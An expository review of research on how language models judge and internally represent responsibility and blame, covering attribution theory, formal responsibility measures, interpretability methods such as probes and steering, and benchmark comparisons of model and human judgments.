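# How language models internally represent who is responsible for an outcome

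## What responsibility is, and what it would mean for a model to represent it

Large language models answer questions about who was at fault in a road accident, an office dispute or a family quarrel, and they apologise for their own mistakes. In both cases, something in the model's computation has to distinguish one agent's part in an event from another's, or the answer would be the same whoever the question was about. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside neural networks such as these, have methods for finding out how the model makes this distinction.

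"Responsibility" refers to several things that can occur separately in ordinary life, and a model could represent one of them without the others. Anyone looking for responsibility inside a model first has to decide which of these to look for.

### Causing, being responsible and being to blame

An agent causes an outcome when the outcome depends in some way on what the agent did. Responsibility is how accountable the agent is for the outcome, given its causal role, knowledge, control and duty. Blame is moral criticism of the agent for a bad outcome, made after weighing excuses and justifications. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) treats each of these as necessary but not sufficient for the next, so someone can cause harm without being responsible for it, or be responsible without deserving blame.

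Someone can cause an outcome without being legally responsible for it. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) discuss a court case about police marksmen who shot a barrister dead. The marksmen clearly caused the death, but they were not legally responsible for it because they had fired in reasonable defence of themselves or others.

Blame also differs from the judgment that something bad or wrong has happened. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, point out that a verdict of "wrong" is about an action, while blame is about a person. Blame also needs grounds. People will accept "it's just wrong" without a reason, but they find it odd when a speaker says a man deserves blame and can't say why. Anger differs from blame too, since a person can be angry at the weather. Without these distinctions, a researcher studying a model's internals could easily mistake a signal that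 tracks bad events or angry language for one that tracks blame.

Bernard Weiner's 1995 account describes how people judge whether someone is responsible for a bad event. An observer first decides whether a person or the situation caused the outcome. If a person did, the observer considers whether that person could have controlled the cause, and then looks for mitigating circumstances. Studies of attitudes to obesity that Weiner reviewed fit this pattern. People do not blame someone for weight caused by an untreatable medical condition, but they may blame someone who did not try a change of diet that would have helped.

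Kelly Shaver's 1985 account is similar to Weiner's but has more steps. After establishing human agency, the observer considers whether the agent foresaw the outcome, intended it and acted freely, and only then weighs justifications and excuses. Mao and Gratch (2012) turned both accounts into a computer program in *Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions*. They describe Shaver's order as strict and Weiner's as looser. They also explain that when an authority coerces someone by limiting their freedom to choose, some or all of the responsibility moves to the authority.

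Malle and colleagues add a distinction between intentional and unintentional acts. In their account, an observer notices that an event broke a norm, establishes that an agent caused it, and then judges whether the agent did so intentionally. If the act was intentional, the observer considers the agent's reasons, and self-defence lowers blame while selfish or vengeful motives raise it. If it was unintentional, the observer instead considers preventability, meaning whether the agent had a duty to prevent the event and was able to. In one experiment they cite, people blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the story drew attention to a precaution the driver could have taken, namely putting on seat belts. The evidence on duty was weaker in 2014, because most experiments had used stories in which the agent obviously had a duty to prevent the event.

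Psychologists disagree about the order of these steps. In the 2012 chapter *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe contrasted theories in which blame follows judgments about the agent's mind with theories in which blame comes first. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, argued that a quick negative reaction leads people to interpret the evidence in a way that supports blame. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to the 2014 theory, proposed that the process runs in both directions and repeats. Even judgments about causation may depend on what the actor knew. In three experiments reported in *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation*, people rated an actor who knew of a possible outcome as more of a cause of it than an ignorant actor who had done the same thing.

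Studying language models does not require settling this argument. Yu and colleagues use the theories to choose what to look for, and do not assume that a model follows the steps. But the argument does suggest a practical difficulty, because if people's sense of blame influences their view of what an agent knew or caused, the text they write mixes these judgments, and a model that learns from that text may mix them too.

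### Five dimensions of attribution

The accounts use overlapping factors. Yu and colleagues identify five, which they call attribution dimensions, and treat each as present or absent for a given agent.

- *Intention*: the agent performed the act deliberately, as part of some goal or plan.
- *Voluntariness*: the agent acted freely, and not under coercion, authority or pressure. An order is enough to remove voluntariness, even without a threat.
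- *Foreknowledge*: the agent knew what the act could lead to, or should have foreseen it given what was knowable at the time.
- *Controllability*: the agent had the practical means, skill or opportunity to prevent the outcome.
- *Obligation*: the agent had a duty to prevent the harm, arising from a role, a relationship or the situation. A subordinate's duty to obey does not count.

Some of these boundaries are choices, and other researchers draw them differently. Malle and colleagues count the ability to foresee an event as part of the capacity to prevent it, whereas the definitions above put foresight under foreknowledge and limit controllability to practical ability. Voluntariness and controllability are also easy to confuse. A clerk whose manager orders them to shred a file is not acting freely, but may still be able to leave the file alone.

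Intention here means acting deliberately, which a person can do without wanting the outcome. Weiner also distinguished intending an act from intending its outcome, and Mao and Gratch hold that the intended outcome matters more for responsibility. A result about intention in the narrower sense therefore shows whether a model represents that someone acted on purpose, but not whether it represents that they meant harm.

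### Three agents and one strike

An example from Yu and colleagues' benchmark of responsibility and blame questions illustrates the dimensions. During an artillery exercise, a general orders a strike on one of two abandoned buildings, A or B, and leaves the choice to a platoon leader. Workers are cleaning inside A. The general does not know this, but the platoon leader does and orders a soldier to fire on A. The soldier, who also knows, fires, and the strike injures the workers.

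Here is how the definitions apply to each agent. Some entries are open to argument.

| | General | Platoon leader | Soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Yes: orders a strike | Yes: chooses A and orders fire | Yes: fires on A |
| Voluntariness | Yes | Yes for the choice of building, though the strike itself was an order | No: acts on an order |
| Foreknowledge | No, unless a general ought to have checked | Yes | Yes |
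| Controllability | Yes: could have named B or called off the strike | Yes: could have chosen B | Partly: could hold fire or speak up, but the story leaves the practical options unclear |
| Obligation | Yes: has command of the exercise | Yes: selects the target and commands the soldier | Weaker: has no command, but knows of the danger |

Intention doesn't distinguish the three agents, since all of them acted deliberately and the story gives no sign that any of them wanted to hurt the workers. The general and the platoon leader differ in foreknowledge. The platoon leader and the soldier differ most clearly in voluntariness, though obligation and perhaps controllability also make the platoon leader more responsible than the soldier. On these grounds, the platoon leader should be the most responsible and the most to blame. A model would need at least two separate pieces of information about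 each agent to reach this ordering for the right reasons.

The general's entry for controllability reflects his practical ability to spare the workers, which is treated separately from his knowledge, though this may seem strange because nobody can avoid a danger they have never heard of. He had every means of sparing them, but no reason to use those means because he didn't know about the danger.

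Mao and Gratch distinguish coercing an act from coercing an outcome. The general required a strike but did not require anyone to hit building A, so the platoon leader cannot shift responsibility for the injuries to the general. The platoon leader ordered the soldier to hit A specifically, so the soldier has a much stronger claim to shift some responsibility to the platoon leader.

The soldier's entry for obligation is the hardest to settle. Malle and colleagues note that knowing about a risk can itself create a duty to take care, so the soldier would have some duty despite having no command. People also seem to judge those who carry out decisions differently from those who make them. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) reports experiments in which people blamed a decision-maker for a bad result but did not praise the same decision when the result was good. This imbalance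 disappeared for the person who only implemented the decision, which suggests that people judge implementers less in moral terms. It is unclear whether this reflects low voluntariness or a separate effect of rank.

The general's part in the injuries was unintentional, so under the Path Model an observer considers the general's duty and capacity to prevent them. The model is harder to apply to the platoon leader, who foresaw the injuries and went ahead. An observer who counts a foreseen side effect as intentional will consider the platoon leader's reasons, while one who does not will consider what the platoon leader should have prevented, though both may reach much the same verdict.

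### A number for degrees of responsibility

The dimensions do not measure exactly how much each person contributed when many people act together. Chockler and Halpern define such a measure in *Responsibility and Blame*. They start from the familiar test that an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test fails when an outcome has more support than it needs. If a candidate wins 11–0, removing any single vote would not change the result, so the test implies that no voter caused the victory.

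Their repair is to allow changes elsewhere in the story first. An act counts as a cause if there is some set of other changes after which the outcome would depend on that act (with further conditions to rule out spurious cases). The degree of responsibility then measures how far the real situation is from one in which the act is decisive:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed. An act that did not cause the outcome has degree 0.

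In the 11–0 vote, five of the other ten voters would have to switch sides before any given voter could reverse the result alone, so k is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six majority voters could reverse the result with no other change, so k is 0 and each has degree 1. The five who voted for the loser have degree 0. The degrees need not add up to 1, because the formula measures how close each person was to being decisive and does not divide a fixed quantity among them.

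The formula assumes that all the facts are known. To account for ignorance, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is the agent's average degree of responsibility over all the situations the agent thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one. In their example, one marksman in a firing squad of ten has live bullets, and nobody knows which one. That marksman has responsibility 1 for the death and the other nine have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has blame 1/10. Blame can also be calculated from what the agent should have known. A doctor who had never heard of a drug's side effect has blame 0 relative to the doctor's own beliefs, but a high degree of blame relative to what a competent doctor would have known.

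In the artillery story, the workers would have been unhurt if the general had given no order, if the platoon leader had chosen B, or if the soldier had held fire (and nobody else had fired instead), so all three agents have responsibility 1. Only the general's blame differs from that of the others. The general gave no thought to anyone being inside and so has blame 0. If the general had known about the workers and thought the platoon leader equally likely to choose either building, the general's blame would have been 1/2. The platoon leader and the soldier both knew what a strike on A would do, so both have blame 1.

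The formal measures do not distinguish the platoon leader from the soldier, though most people would see a large difference between them. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative courses of action, and say that moral questions need both. Mao and Gratch criticize this, arguing that a theory that bases blame on knowledge alone has no room for freedom of choice. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, a later review by Halpern (2014), describes a refined definition of cause that takes account of what is normal or typical, because normality affects what people call a cause. The original measure is still useful because it gives an exact value for only the causal part of responsibility.

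### How researchers look inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has its own vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors are called the model's activations, or hidden states. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta with about a billion parameters, has 16 layers, each with around two thousand numbers per token.

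Each layer adds the outputs of attention and a feed-forward network to a token's vector (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*). Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the feed-forward network works on the token's own vector. Through attention, the vector at the end of a question about the soldier can hold facts from three sentences earlier. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token. Researchers therefore often read activations at the last token, which must hold the information the model needs for its answer.

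A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from activations. Suppose the property is foreknowledge. A researcher runs the model on many stories, records the vector z at one layer, and labels each case 1 if the agent in question knew what would happen and 0 if not. The probe learns a weight for each number in the vector and computes

p = σ(w · z + b)

where w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ squashes the total into a probability. The researcher then tries the probe on stories it has not seen. Its success rate is the property's decodability. When one label is more common than the other, balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two labels, is a fairer score, and guessing gives 50%.

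Tak and colleagues trained probes of this kind on ten open models, including Llama 3.2 1B and OLMo 2 13B, to recover the emotion in short personal accounts. Accuracy rose through the early layers and levelled off around the middle layers, by layer 10 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B. They kept only the accounts that a model had already classified correctly, so the pattern describes successful cases.

Even if a probe decodes a property accurately, the model may not use that property, because activations carry much information about the text that may have no bearing on the answer. The probe may also detect words that correlate with knowledge or duty rather than knowledge or duty themselves. Training the same kind of probe on fragments of the raw text shows how well the wording alone predicts the label. If the training procedure is sound, shuffling the training labels should reduce accuracy to about 50%.

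To find out whether a property matters, researchers have to intervene. Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs:

new activation = old activation + α × v

Here v is a direction, such as the weights of a trained probe, and α sets the strength. Subtracting v has the opposite effect. If v stands for foreknowledge, adding it while the model answers a question about the general should make the answer harsher. Tak and colleagues steered Llama 3.2 1B along directions for the judgments that psychologists link to emotions. One is self-agency, the judgment that one caused an event oneself. Its counterpart, other-agency, is the judgment that someone else caused it. Strengthening self-agency moved the model's answers from sadness towards guilt, as the psychology predicts.

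Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. The researcher runs the model on a source text and a target text, replaces some of the target's activations with those from the source, and lets the model finish. If the answer switches to the one that fits the source, the copied activations carried the information that decided it. In Llama 3.2 1B, Tak and colleagues found that copying the last token's hidden states from early layers did nothing, while copying them from about layer 10 onwards usually changed the answer to the source text's emotion. Patching is good for finding where a decision forms but less good for identifying the information behind it, because it copies everything stored at that place.

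Probes and steering vectors both start from a concept the researcher has chosen, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few directions, called features, from a set of often many thousands. Nearly all features are off for any one piece of text. Because of this sparsity, researchers can often give a single feature a meaning by reading the passages that activate it and looking for what they share. They can also hold a feature at a fixed value, or "clamp" it, to see how the model's output changes. The label is still the researcher's guess from examples, so a feature that is active on apologies might track remorse, politeness or the word "sorry".

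### Four tests for a representation of responsibility

These methods support claims of very different strength. The claim that a model represents an ingredient of responsibility, and that its judgments depend on it, requires four kinds of evidence.

1. *Decoding*: a probe can recover the property from activations in stories it has not seen, and does so better than the wording alone allows.
2. *Influence*: changing the property's representation changes the model's judgment in the expected direction.
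3. *Specificity*: the change comes from that property and not from something that travels with it.
4. *Agent*: the property attaches to the right agent.

A result can pass the decoding test and fail on influence, which would mean that the model has the information but doesn't use it. Specificity is hard to establish. Any large enough push to a model's activations may change its answer, so a fair comparison uses a random vector of the same size. An edit just before the answer might also only favour the word "high", in which case it would raise the answer to any question with the same options, even an unrelated one about the weather. The dimensions also overlap in real stories, where people who have a duty to prevent harm often also have the power to do so. Yu and colleagues subtract from each direction the part it shares with the directions for the other dimensions, and acknowledge that this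 removes only the linear overlap their probes can detect.

The agent test is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a researcher has two stories with three agents each. In the artillery strike, the platoon leader and the soldier know about the workers and the general does not. In the other story, nobody knows of any danger. A signal that indicates only whether *someone* in the story knew would label all three agents "knew" in the first story and "did not know" in the second. Those labels are right for both agents who knew and for three of the four who did not, so the signal has a high balanced accuracy of 87.5% even though it cannot distinguish the general from the soldier.

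Steering can mislead in the same way. If a vector raises the general's rating from low to medium but raises the soldier's and the platoon leader's ratings just as much, it has made the model harsher without changing how responsible it rates each agent relative to the others. For this reason, Yu and colleagues score both whether each of a model's ratings matches the human one and whether the ratings put the agents within a story in the right order.

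A better experiment keeps the story fixed and asks about a different agent, or swaps the roles of two named people and leaves the rest of the wording alone. A signal that represents who is responsible should change with these edits, while one that represents only the presence of blame will not. The difference matters most when the model is itself one of the agents. If a file disappears while a model and a user are working on it together, a supervisor needs to know whether the signal marks the mistake as the model's or the user's, not just that somebody made one.

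## How models assign responsibility and blame when asked

The simplest way to study how a model judges responsibility is to give it a story and ask who is responsible. The answers show how closely its judgments match people's, and any account of the model's internals should explain those answers.

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison of models' judgments with people's, used 206 short stories from 24 cognitive science papers. In one, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who is not allowed to get on, climbs up too, and the horse breaks. People tend to say that Billy caused this, although it took the weight of both children. Most of the stories are about causes, and the rest are about whether a harmful act was morally permissible. Twenty-five people answered yes or no to each story, and the researchers classed each set of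 answers as yes, no or ambiguous. GPT-4, the best model they tried, matched the people's class on 43.1% of the causal stories and 41.9% of the moral ones.

Nie and colleagues also estimated how much each factor in a story affected the answers, by comparing how often people or models said "yes" when the factor was present and when it was absent. People were more inclined to pick out someone who broke a rule than someone who did something merely unusual, while two of OpenAI's models showed the opposite tendency. After seeing a few examples, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 could identify the causal factors in a story with 85.5% accuracy, but its causal verdicts matched people's on only 37.8% of the stories, so recognising the factors was not the main difficulty.

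### Building a benchmark for responsibility and blame

Yu and colleagues ask how much blame each of several people in a story deserves, which *MoCa* did not ask. Each question is about one person's responsibility or blame and has four possible answers: no, low, medium or high.

The stories come from two sources. The first is a set of 472 controlled vignettes, including the artillery strike, built from 11 templates that cover events such as traffic accidents, allergic reactions and laboratory injuries. Each template fixes some of the five attribution dimensions and varies others. For example, in the stories about chains of command, rank determines intention, voluntariness and obligation, while foreknowledge and controllability vary between versions. The second is a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask others to judge it. A language model rewrote 864 of these posts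 as short neutral stories with invented names, and a second model checked the results. Every story exists in both English and Chinese.

Two social psychologists, working separately and without knowing the hypotheses, answered all 8,800 questions. They gave the same answer to 86.8% of them. Some agreement would happen by luck, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

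Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more than chance predicts, given how often each uses each answer, and 1 when they always agree. The experts' kappa averaged 0.826. Yu and colleagues dropped every question on which the experts differed, leaving 7,639 questions.

This gives each question a single reference answer but narrows the human standard. The filter removed about 17% of the questions on Reddit disputes and 11% of those on vignettes, so the everyday conflicts that remain are probably the clearer ones. Two experts can't show how much the public would disagree, and a model may lose a mark for an answer that many ordinary readers would choose. The instructions told the experts to consider knowledge, control and duty when rating responsibility, so they may account for some of any link between those factors and the ratings.

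### Setting the level and getting the order right

Yu and colleagues asked 32 models the questions. They accessed nine through companies' online services, including Grok-4.3, GPT-5-mini, Claude-Haiku-4.5 and Gemini-3.5-flash, and ran the other 23, open models with 0.5 to 120 billion parameters, themselves. They did not test the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the results may understate what the strongest systems can do.

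Accuracy is the share of answers that exactly match the experts' answers. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely a model's ranking of the people in each vignette matches the experts' ranking, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). Grok-4.3 scored highest on both measures, with 58.00% accuracy and a rank correlation of 0.627, averaged over responsibility and blame.

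The experts chose "high" so often that a model could match them on 42.7% of the responsibility questions by always giving that answer, without reading the stories. This is the baseline for judging the 58%. The 32 models averaged 43.10%, which is hardly any better. On blame, always answering "high" would score 31.5%, and the models averaged 39.82%.

Raw accuracy was therefore higher for responsibility than for blame, but rank correlation was higher for blame, averaging 0.400 compared with 0.348 for responsibility. A model can have zero accuracy and still rank people perfectly. This happens if, for example, the experts rate the general's blame as low, the soldier's as medium and the platoon leader's as high, and the model answers no, low and medium blame, respectively.

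Yu and colleagues argue that setting a level of blame requires finer judgments about severity and excuses, which a model can get wrong even when it correctly identifies who deserves more. The test's design may also contribute, because the experts had written definitions of the four levels, whereas the models were given only the words "high, medium, low, no". The distribution of the experts' ratings may matter too. In the vignettes, they rated responsibility as medium or high about 70% of the time but used the four levels of blame almost equally. A model that tends to give harsh ratings will therefore match many of the responsibility ratings even if it doesn't distinguish between the people in a story.

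Ranking was much harder when one person had authority over another. For responsibility, Grok-4.3's rank correlation was 0.665 in stories about people with no special relationship, but only 0.320 in chains of command and 0.231 where one person supervised another. Its correlation for blame fell less. These are the stories in which people contribute in different ways, so a general impression that something bad happened does little to help rank them.

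Many models also did worse when the person had not acted deliberately. GPT-5-mini matched the experts' blame ratings on 54.33% of questions about deliberate acts and 33.13% of the rest. Gemma3-4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 44.87% to 10.78%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. A score that low suggests a consistent error, such as failing to lower blame when an act was not deliberate. Grok-4.3 showed no such drop on blame. The two groups of questions differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of intention.

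Larger models agreed more with the experts. Among the 23 open models, the logarithm of parameter count accounted for about 77% of the variation in accuracy and 81% of the variation in rank correlation. Training also matters, since accuracy on responsibility rose from 37.77% to 42.26% to 48.43% over three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models of similar size (7 or 8 billion parameters).

The size trend affects how much we can learn from looking inside these models. Yu and colleagues examined the activations of five of the open models, two of which could barely do the task. Llama 3.2 1B matched the experts on about 14% of responsibility questions and had a rank correlation for blame of 0.009. The figures for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B were 28.54% and 0.046. If either model represents who knew what, that information has little visible effect on its answers. Qwen3-4B was the best of the five at ranking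 blame, with a correlation of 0.512.

### Asking for the five dimensions first

If models go wrong because they overlook a factor, a reminder might help. Yu and colleagues asked each question in four ways, one of which told the model to analyse the five dimensions, listed by name, before answering. These are the averages over all 32 models and both kinds of question:

| Instruction | Accuracy | Rank correlation |
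|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40.45% | 0.373 |
| Reason step by step | 43.13% | 0.397 |
| Give an answer, then review it | 40.33% | 0.337 |
| Analyse the five dimensions first | 41.93% | 0.387 |

On average, naming the dimensions helped a little, but less than simply asking models to reason. The effect varied widely between models. On blame, naming the dimensions raised the score of Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5 from 51.14% to 58.45% but lowered GPT-5-nano's from 49.84% to 44.12%.

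The prompt did not define the dimensions. A model could reasonably count the soldier's duty to obey as an obligation, which the benchmark's definition excludes. The prompt also did not explain how to combine the five dimensions into one answer, which is difficult even when their values are known. Yu and colleagues wrote a fixed rule based on attribution theory and gave it the correct value of every dimension where one was available. The rule matched the experts on 46.91% of blame questions, better than most of the models but well below Grok-4.3's 60.03%. A wrong level of blame is therefore poor evidence that a model has missed one of the dimensions.

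### Effort and force when two people lift a box

A simpler task makes it easier to identify what models respond to, because each theory's predictions can be written down as numbers. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Actual or counterfactual?*, told ten models about pairs of contestants who try to lift a box together. For each contestant, the prompt gives three quantities:

- *Strength* is the most force the contestant could exert, from 1 to 10.
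- *Effort* is the share of that strength the contestant uses.
- *Force* is strength multiplied by effort.

The lift succeeds if the two forces add up to at least the weight of the box. The model then rates each contestant's credit for a success, or blame for a failure, from 0 to 10.

Two contestants try to lift a box of weight 8. Contestant A has strength 8 but makes half an effort, exerting a force of 4. Contestant B has strength 3 and makes a full effort, exerting a force of 3. The lift fails because their combined force is 7. A is at fault for holding back if blame depends on effort, but B is more at fault if it depends on force, because B contributed less.

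Xiang and colleagues compare the language models with seven formulas from psychology, called cognitive models. Three use only the force a contestant applied, the contestant's maximum strength, or the effort the contestant made. Three others are counterfactual, which means they depend on whether more effort would have changed the result. For A, the calculation covers every effort level above 50% in steps of one percentage point. A needs a force of 5 to make up the difference, which takes 62.5% of A's strength, so 38 of the 50 higher levels are enough. A's chance of making the lift succeed is therefore 38/50, or 0.76. B is already at full effort, so B's chance is 0.

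The first counterfactual formula blames a contestant according to their own chance of changing the result. The second blames them more when their partner had little chance of doing so, and the third averages these two. The seventh formula, the ensemble, averages the third with lack of effort. For this lift, the formulas give the following scores, which are comparable only within a row:

| Cognitive model | Blame score | A | B | Who gets more blame |
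|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | 10 − force | 6 | 7 | B |
| Strength | strength | 8 | 3 | A |
| Effort | 1 − effort | 0.50 | 0 | A |
| Own counterfactual | own chance of changing the result | 0.76 | 0 | A |
| Partner's counterfactual | 1 − partner's chance | 1 | 0.24 | A |
| Both counterfactuals | average of the two rows above | 0.88 | 0.12 | A |
| Ensemble | average of effort and both counterfactuals | 0.69 | 0.06 | A |

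B gets more blame only under the force formula. That formula also best fit seven of the ten language models, including all four Llama models. People's judgments, which came from an earlier experiment, correlated with the ensemble at 0.92 for failed lifts and 0.90 for successful ones.

The difference shows up mainly in failures. GPT-4's ratings of blame correlated at 0.71 with the force formula, 0.49 with effort and 0.34 with the ensemble. For successful lifts, its ratings of credit correlated at 0.82 with force and 0.79 with the ensemble, too close to say which formula describes GPT-4 better. Xiang and colleagues suggest that models may be worse at imagining how a failure could have become a success than the reverse. Credit may also be a weaker test, since several formulas fit it about equally well.

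Two models tended to give higher ratings to whoever lifted more, whether they were rating credit or blame. Ratings from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B had a correlation with the force formula of 0.85 for credit and −0.78 for blame. GPT-3.5 showed a weaker form of the same pattern. Both models would appear to judge contributions sensibly if a researcher looked only at their ratings for successful lifts.

A companion paper from the same group, *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (2025), examines GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 more closely. In each of its 55 scenarios, two contestants match in strength, effort or force. When the contestants made equal efforts and failed, people blamed them about equally, while the models blamed the weaker one more. When they exerted equal force, people blamed the stronger contestant, who had held back, more,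 while the models gave both similar ratings.

The prompts state each contestant's effort, so the models did not have to infer it. Either effort had little influence on their judgments, or those judgments did not account for what more effort would have achieved. Xiang and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including limited counterfactual reasoning and training text that emphasizes results over effort, but did not test them. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and larger models' judgments about failures were closer to people's, so newer systems may rely less on force.

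In a second experiment, the three OpenAI models awarded bonuses instead of assigning blame. Like people, they gave smaller bonuses after a failed lift. This resembles outcome bias, the tendency to judge the same conduct more harshly because it turned out badly. But it is weak evidence for that bias, because a pair that fails has by definition exerted too little force to lift its box.

### Acting, not acting and answering "no"

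Every contestant in the lifting task does something, but people can also be responsible for harm they allowed. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared language models with people on moral dilemmas. The models, as listed in the preprint, were GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. They usually favoured inaction, more strongly than people did. Every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", even when the question was reworded without changing the physical action. People did not show this bias.

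*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests for omission bias by describing each dilemma twice. In one dilemma, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down only if the driver tells them to, and the question is whether the driver should. In the second, the friend is about to put it down, and the question is whether the driver should stop them. Anyone who thinks the deer should die quickly will answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Answering no to both means choosing inaction twice, even though the deer survives in the first version and dies in the second.

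Eight models answered 218 such pairs. The share of double "no" answers ranged from 6.3% for Gemini-2.0-flash to 55.0% for Gemma-3-12B. In each of three model families, the larger model had a lower share. For example, it was 49.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and 11.0% for Llama-3.1-70B. Gemini-2.0-flash answered "yes" to both versions in 22.7% of pairs, so its low share of double "no" answers does not mean it was more consistent than the others. The models' average rate was 30% on these pairs, which the researchers had selected as likely to bring out the bias, and about 17% on a random sample from the full pool.

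In this design, inaction always corresponds to the answer "no". A model biased toward answering "no" would therefore look the same as one biased toward inaction, and Cheung and colleagues' results suggest that a bias toward "no" is common. Both studies also had models judge what someone should do, whereas blame concerns what someone has already done. A model that advises against intervening might still assign blame to a lifeguard who watched a swimmer drown, because a lifeguard has a duty to act.

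In *OMIT the Action*, double "no" answers became less common, on average, when models reasoned step by step or stated a moral principle before answering. They became more common when models gave a tentative answer first and then argued against it. Lee and colleagues suggest that once a model has given a cautious answer, its later reasoning may serve to justify it. That might also explain why, when Yu and colleagues compared instructions on their benchmark, having models review a first answer did not improve accuracy.

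### From answers to internal variables

Answers also depend on details that have nothing to do with fault. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) reports that six model families changed their judgments of fairness across 27 versions of 550 sentences that differed only in gender and pronoun. Even the best-performing model was 22.9% more likely to call a sentence unfair when the sentence used a second-person plural male form. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral choices, and they argue that earlier conclusions about those choices do not hold up. Yu and colleagues' prompts always list the four levels in the same order, from "high" to "no", so any preference models have for a position in the list could also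 have affected the scores.

Even when a model answers consistently, several different internal variables could produce its answers. If two contestants are equally strong, the one who tries harder also exerts more force, so a model that tracks effort and a model that tracks force will blame the same person. Researchers need a case such as A and B's failed lift to tell the two models apart, and they can construct such cases only for variables they have thought of.

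Changing one fact in a story gives stronger evidence. Suppose a model rates the general's blame as low when the general doesn't know about the workers and high when the general does. The model's activations must then differ between the two versions. The difference could represent what the general knew, but it could also reflect a broader impression that the general is a bad person, or a response to the word "knew". Asking about the soldier too would help to distinguish these possibilities.

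An answer that stays the same is harder to interpret. The model may not have encoded the new fact, or may have encoded it without using it. It may also have shifted slightly towards a harsher answer without reaching the next of the four levels. Xiang and colleagues partly avoid this last problem by averaging over the probabilities that a model assigns to each number. A model that is 40% likely to answer 5 and 60% likely to answer 10 gets a score of 8, so a small change in these probabilities changes the score even when the most likely answer stays the same.

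None of the agents in Yu and colleagues' stories or the lifting task is an AI system, so a model's ratings of generals and contestants may poorly predict how it would divide blame between a user and itself.

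## What can be read from a model's activations about who acted and who is at fault

Before a model can judge who is responsible for an event, it has to work out who did what to whom. "The lawyer saved the author" and "the author saved the lawyer" contain the same words, but the two people swap the thematic roles of agent (the person who acts) and patient (the person acted on). A model that confused these roles could not attribute knowledge, duty or fault to the right person.

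### Who did what to whom

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, looked for thematic roles in four models: BERT and GPT-2 small, with just over 100 million parameters each, and the larger Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B. All four were trained only to predict words, without human feedback. The researchers wrote 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" and altered each in several ways. One version kept the roles but used the passive ("the author was saved by the lawyer"), while another swapped the roles in the active form ("the author saved the lawyer"). They then took the vector at a token that can hold information about the whole sentence, such as the final full stop, and measured how close each version's vector was to the original's.

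In every model, the sentence with swapped roles was closer to the original than the passive sentence with the same meaning was. When 120 people rated pairs of these sentences for similarity, they judged the passive sentence to be closer. Grammar therefore shaped the models' vectors more than roles did.

A measure of overall similarity could miss information about roles, since only a few of the 4,096 numbers that Llama 2 7B has per token might encode it. Denning and colleagues therefore tested whether a linear classifier could tell from the activations if two sentences assigned the roles in the same way. They used 1,200 sentences in 12 grammatical structures, including awkward ones such as "It was the woman who the man gave the milk to." They trained the classifier on ten of the structures and tested it on the other two. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. In the best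 layer, which was in GPT-2, it ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures were tested, so the classifier had probably learned patterns that apply only to some structures.

The researchers found a much clearer signal in BERT's attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each set how much one token draws on another. A classifier reached 79% accuracy using only the weights that one head placed between the main words. In that head, the verb gave more weight to the agent than to the patient in most structures, regardless of where the two nouns appeared. The method requires words to be able to attend to later words as well as earlier ones, so the researchers could not apply it to the other three models.

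A model can extract who acted with little effect on the overall pattern of its activations. Looking for responsibility by comparing whole activation vectors may therefore miss information that a trained probe or a study of individual attention heads would find.

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four small models from scratch on Wikipedia text. They then froze each model's layers and trained a simple readout to find the words that answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" Overlap with the correct answer, scored from 0 to 100, rose from 36.4 for the smallest model to 44.7 for the largest. Models with random, untrained layers scored about 25. Training all of the largest model on the task raised its score to 65.8, so ordinary language training had supplied only part of what the task requires. The frozen-layer scores may partly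 reflect adaptation to the task, because training the readout could also adjust the vectors that represent words at the model's input.

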